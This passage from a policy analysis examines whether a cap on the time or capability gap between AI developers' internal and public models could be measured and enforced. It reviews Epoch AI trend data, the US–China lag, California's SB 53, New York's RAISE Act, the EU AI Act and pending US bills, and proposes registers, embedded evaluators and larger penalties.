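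### Evidence that would settle it

If a cap sped up the race, the best public score on the ECI should rise faster than the steady 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds it has risen since September 2024. But a cap could also raise that score without speeding up anyone's research. If it shortened the typical wait for a release by three months, the score would jump once, by about 3.5 points. To tell whether research had sped up, analysts would have to measure the trend after that jump, preferably using scores for internal models.

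A modest change in the trend could take years to detect. If progress became 16% faster, the best score after a year would be only about 2 points higher than expected, while Epoch AI's 90% intervals for several record-setting models from this period are 3 to 5 points wide.

The money and computing power that developers devote to research tools would help show whether a cap slows progress or speeds up the race. A shrinking gap between the leader and its rivals wouldn't settle the question, because the gap should shrink in either case. If a cap slows progress by weakening the incentive to automate research, developers should devote less of both to these tools than they did before the rule. If they devote as much as before while rivals speed up, the cap is probably accelerating the race. A regulator would need figures on both from before the cap took effect.

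Without a new law, researchers could still compare how fast xAI's models improved before and after Anthropic cut the company off in January 2026. One company's record over a few months would be weak evidence, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### The effect on a national lead

A cap in one country could help developers in another, so a government considering a cap would have to weigh the loss to its own developers. In the United States, the main concern is China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. The estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and a list of models that runs to December 2025.

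In a separate analysis from May 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates overlap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. That figure measures performance, not time, so it doesn't conflict with a lag of several months.

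Even lags in months depend on the method. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to an average gap of 8 ECI points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that developers release models in steps, so a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That beat GPT-5, which was more than eight months old, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Either age could serve as its lag, and scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines instead.

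All these estimates compare released models. If staff at American developers get models three and a half months before the public, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, the models they use may be about ten months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That assumes Chinese developers release their own models promptly.

Releasing American models earlier wouldn't by itself shorten that ten-month lead, because American staff would get each model on the same day as before. It would let Chinese developers with access use each model sooner. A Chinese developer with full access to Claude would have had research tools three and a half months behind those of Anthropic's staff, and a 90-day cap would have cut that gap to three months. A developer with no access would have gained nothing directly. But if an American company complied by keeping a model from its own staff, the United States could lose some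 of its lead whether or not anyone in China could use the model.

Access is therefore the main uncertainty. Claude was never officially available in China, but developers there routinely found ways to use it, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs create new hurdles*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that Fable 5's new restrictions might make it "nearly impossible" for them to use the model to speed up their own development. This is his judgement, and nobody appears to have measured how much Claude helped these developers before the restrictions.

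The United States could try to protect its lead by allowing only a vetted list of domestic developers to use the leader's model for research, while still blocking Chinese developers. China would still get some of the benefit if an American company on the list used that model to build an open-weight one. Alternatively, both countries could adopt the same rule. Supporters of internal model transparency expect that China would accept, since the country that is behind gains most from sharing, but for the same reason the United States would have more to lose.

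## Could a regulator enforce a cap under existing law?

No regulator could enforce a cap today, because no law appears to set one. California and New York make large developers report on the risks of internal use, but the reports don't have to show which models staff are using, when they started using them, or how far those models are ahead of the public ones. Even if a legislature passed a cap, a regulator without those facts couldn't tell whether a developer had broken it.

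*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that states were regulating AI without a comprehensive federal law. None of the main AI bills in Congress appears to limit the gap between a developer's internal and public models.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. The framework must cover internal use and describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

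Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act doesn't require these summaries to name a model, give the date when staff began using it or compare it with a public one. The public transparency report that accompanies a release must give the release date. California therefore learns when a model was released but not when internal use began, and a time-lag cap would measure the interval between those dates.

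Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including those that involve internal use. The definition is narrow, covering mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. In the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

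The transparency report could lengthen the gap, but probably not by much. The developer must publish it before or at release, with no waiting period afterwards, and a system card can serve as the report. A developer that has already done its risk assessments can publish the report and release the model on the same day. The law lengthens the gap only if the developer puts off those assessments until its staff are already using the model.

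SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use. A drafter should not copy that definition, because releasing a model to one outside customer would then satisfy the cap.

SB 53 might let the state enforce a cap that a developer adopted voluntarily, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. If a company wrote a 90-day limit into its framework to manage catastrophic risk, the attorney general could arguably sue when it missed the deadline. But the company could remove the limit at any time, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

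### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's provisions on internal use. It requires the same summaries every three months and also leaves "extensively" undefined. A developer that wants a different reporting schedule needs the agreement of the new office that will administer the Act. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

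New York will keep a register of developers, not models. A large developer must file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew the filing every two years. Developers also pay a share of the office's running costs.

The Act lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to list their internal models, with the date staff first used each one, would seem to fit that power. A cap probably wouldn't, because it would regulate what developers do as well as what they report. New York could therefore collect some of the facts needed for a cap under existing law, but it would need a new law to impose one.

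The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company in San Francisco might avoid reporting an internal model by blocking its New York staff from using it.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers much internal use, although nobody has tested its boundaries. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think that exemption extends to using AI to speed up the development of commercial models.

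The Act is less clear about general-purpose models, because its scope clause mentions only those that a company places on the market. Kwon and Casper point to a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act) that treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Connecting a model to the company's code and tools would usually count.

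Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must submit a detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper write that if a model stays purely internal, European regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

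This is hard to reconcile with the recital. If internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should also be due when that use begins. European regulators would then have a record of most of the strong models in internal use in the EU, and the report would not add to the gap. If the report is due only when the model goes on sale, staff can use the model during the four or more weeks of testing that the code recommends.

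### The US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme could ask developers for their code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper think the duty to cooperate arguably extends to a company that uses a large model only for its own research. But the bill bans releasing a model without complying, so the ban wouldn't affect a model that never leaves the company. They say a developer could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill, and officials would have no way of finding out unless an employee told them or the company released the model.

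This bill would probably widen the gap more than the California, New York or EU rules, because a developer's staff could use a model for as long as the department took to evaluate it. If a 90-day cap were also in force, it might require a release that the bill forbade, unless Congress also suspended internal use during the evaluation.

### Newer bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create federal duties similar to those in California and New York. According to Fist and colleagues, developers would have to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential reports on the risks of internal use, and report incidents within 72 hours. They would also have to submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

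As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new risk-transparency obligations, which might stop New York from creating a register of internal models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan outlined a revision in November that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text was not yet public. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what they will do about AI.

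The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a developer to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. Such models most worry supporters of a cap. A release-before-use rule needs a similar trigger, but the bill's trigger would lead only to a report.

Senate negotiators are also reportedly drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If that power covered only public releases, it would widen the gap between internal and public models each time officials used it, as some of the government's restrictions did in June.

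### How gaps in these laws would weaken a cap

Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in how the California, New York and EU rules and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill deal with internal use. A cap based on the same provisions would have all three.

Unclear scope would let a developer delay the start of the time limit. Suppose a 90-day limit began with "extensive" internal use. If the company argued that 50 researchers working with a model for two months was not extensive, it would get 150 days. A broad research exemption would be worse, since research is the use that a cap is meant to limit. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Regulators would find that harder to check than a threshold based on computing power.

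Assessments at fixed times would leave long periods without checks. If a developer submitted a quarterly summary on January 1 and its staff started using a new model on January 2, the next summary would be due around April 1, the day before a 90-day deadline expired. Similarly, under a capability-margin cap, a developer that was 1 point ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index at one quarterly test could, at the recent pace of progress, exceed a 4-point margin before the next.

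The EU code and the state laws partly address this by requiring new assessments or disclosures after significant changes, but the developer judges which changes are significant. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that passes an assessment in January and then gets daily fine-tuning and new tools in February. By March it may be far more capable, but the developer can call each change too small to report.

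Regulators' dependence on what companies tell them would be the biggest obstacle to enforcement. Outsiders such as customers, researchers and journalists can examine a public model but not an internal one. The power to demand documents helps only if officials know what to ask for and which company has it. Under a cap, the developer would supply both the internal model's date of first use and its score, and could hide a breach by leaving the model out of its report.

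Employees may be the only people who can expose that. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of the engineers who would know when a model came into use. Those engineers could still rely on California's general whistleblower law. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protections in the RAISE Act.

### Proposals for more disclosure

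Researchers have made several proposals that would give regulators some of the missing facts. The most directly useful comes from Fist and colleagues, who want companies to publish how their internal and public models differ in capability and benchmark scores, which is the gap a capability-margin cap would limit. They also want figures on how much computing power each company devotes to research and to serving customers, which a regulator would need to enforce a split between the two.

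Like supporters of a cap, Fist and colleagues worry that a widening gap could concentrate power in the leading company. But they recommend that companies disclose the gap voluntarily, and would reserve legal mandates for subjects such as risk management and incidents. They consider the risks plausible but hard to evaluate, so they favour measures that impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small and that avoid creating a regulator likely to be misused. A cap would be harder to justify by that standard, because it would burden developers even if research never accelerated much.

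They do leave room for stronger action later. If automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, they would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. That is closer to the proposed split of computing power than to a cap on the gap.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy focuses on improving the reports that developers already have to write. Maheshwari and colleagues offer a common standard for the Californian, New York and European rules, and say that regular, detailed reports may be one of the few ways to find risks from internal use before they cause harm. They propose that developers write a report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, and include an argument that the model is safe. If each report included the date of first use, a regulator could count 90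 days from that date.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, starts from the view that developers should provide evidence that their internal models are safe. It then weighs the benefits and risks of each kind of disclosure and considers how to reduce the risks. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* also recommends that companies share test results with selected agencies. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

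None of these proposals has a cap among its main recommendations. They are mostly meant to find out whether internal models are safe and how fast research is speeding up, and a company can answer both questions without releasing a model. Disclosure also doesn't require choosing one measure of capability, since a company can publish results on many.

### What an enforcer would need

In a **register of internal models**, a developer would record each model's date of first use, the models it descends from and the date of any public release. No such register appears to exist. New York could probably create one by rule, and the federal government may also be able to create one under existing law. Fist and colleagues note that in January 2024 the federal government used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to collect information privately from frontier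 developers. The government proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

The register would be only as reliable as the records it draws on. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, one developer said that it logged all internal use and kept the logs for at least 30 days. If it deleted them after 30 days, an inspector who arrived on day 91 would find no logs from the first two months. The survey predates GPT-6 Astra, so practices may have changed. A cap would need a rule that developers keep logs for at least a year, which would also let inspectors find breaches that had already ended.

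A cap defined as a capability margin always requires the same tests on internal and public models, and one defined as a time lag sometimes does. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

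One developer told the Future of Life Institute that it completed outside safety tests before broad internal deployment, another said it completed them afterwards, and a third said it had done only some of them beforehand. Every developer would have to test its models before any internal use for a margin to apply from the first day.

Evaluators with inside access would have to check that the register is complete and that the model tested is the one staff use. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

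METR's work inside Anthropic, which began before that pledge, gave METR unreleased models' scores, which no regulator has a legal right to receive regularly. But a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge. For a regulator to enforce a cap, evaluators would need a legal right to stay and a duty to tell the regulator about a missed deadline.

Government staff could do the same job. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place its own people inside frontier companies, and say the agency needs at least $84 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would authorise $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. If the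 register were reliable, even auditors who came twice a year could establish that a developer had missed a deadline.

**A penalty larger than the value of the lead.** Existing fines are far too small. A developer that only sometimes gets caught will comply for financial reasons only if

*fine > value of the extra exclusive use ÷ chance of getting caught.*

If 60 extra days of exclusive access to a model are worth $600 million to its developer and the chance of getting caught is one in three, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion to deter a breach. The table applies the penalties in current laws and proposals to a 60-day breach, assuming that a cap would carry the same penalties and that the breach would count as a single first violation.

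| Law or proposal | Status | Maximum penalty | Maximum for a 60-day breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | $1 million per violation per day | $60 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | $2 million a day | $120 million |
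| AI Kill Switch Act, for defying an emergency order | Introduced in July 2026 | $20 million a day | $1.2 billion |

Even the highest of these would fall short in the example, which uses invented figures. Kwon and Casper suggest scaling fines to a company's revenue, or making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent their internal systems. Personal liability would suit a cap well, since enforcement would depend heavily on developers reporting dates honestly. They also suggest restricting a company's releases until its internal use complies, but this would widen the gap that a cap is meant to limit.

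An order to stop using the model internally would be more effective, because it would end the developer's advantage without requiring an estimate of what it was worth. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which has no outside customers, would be exempt.
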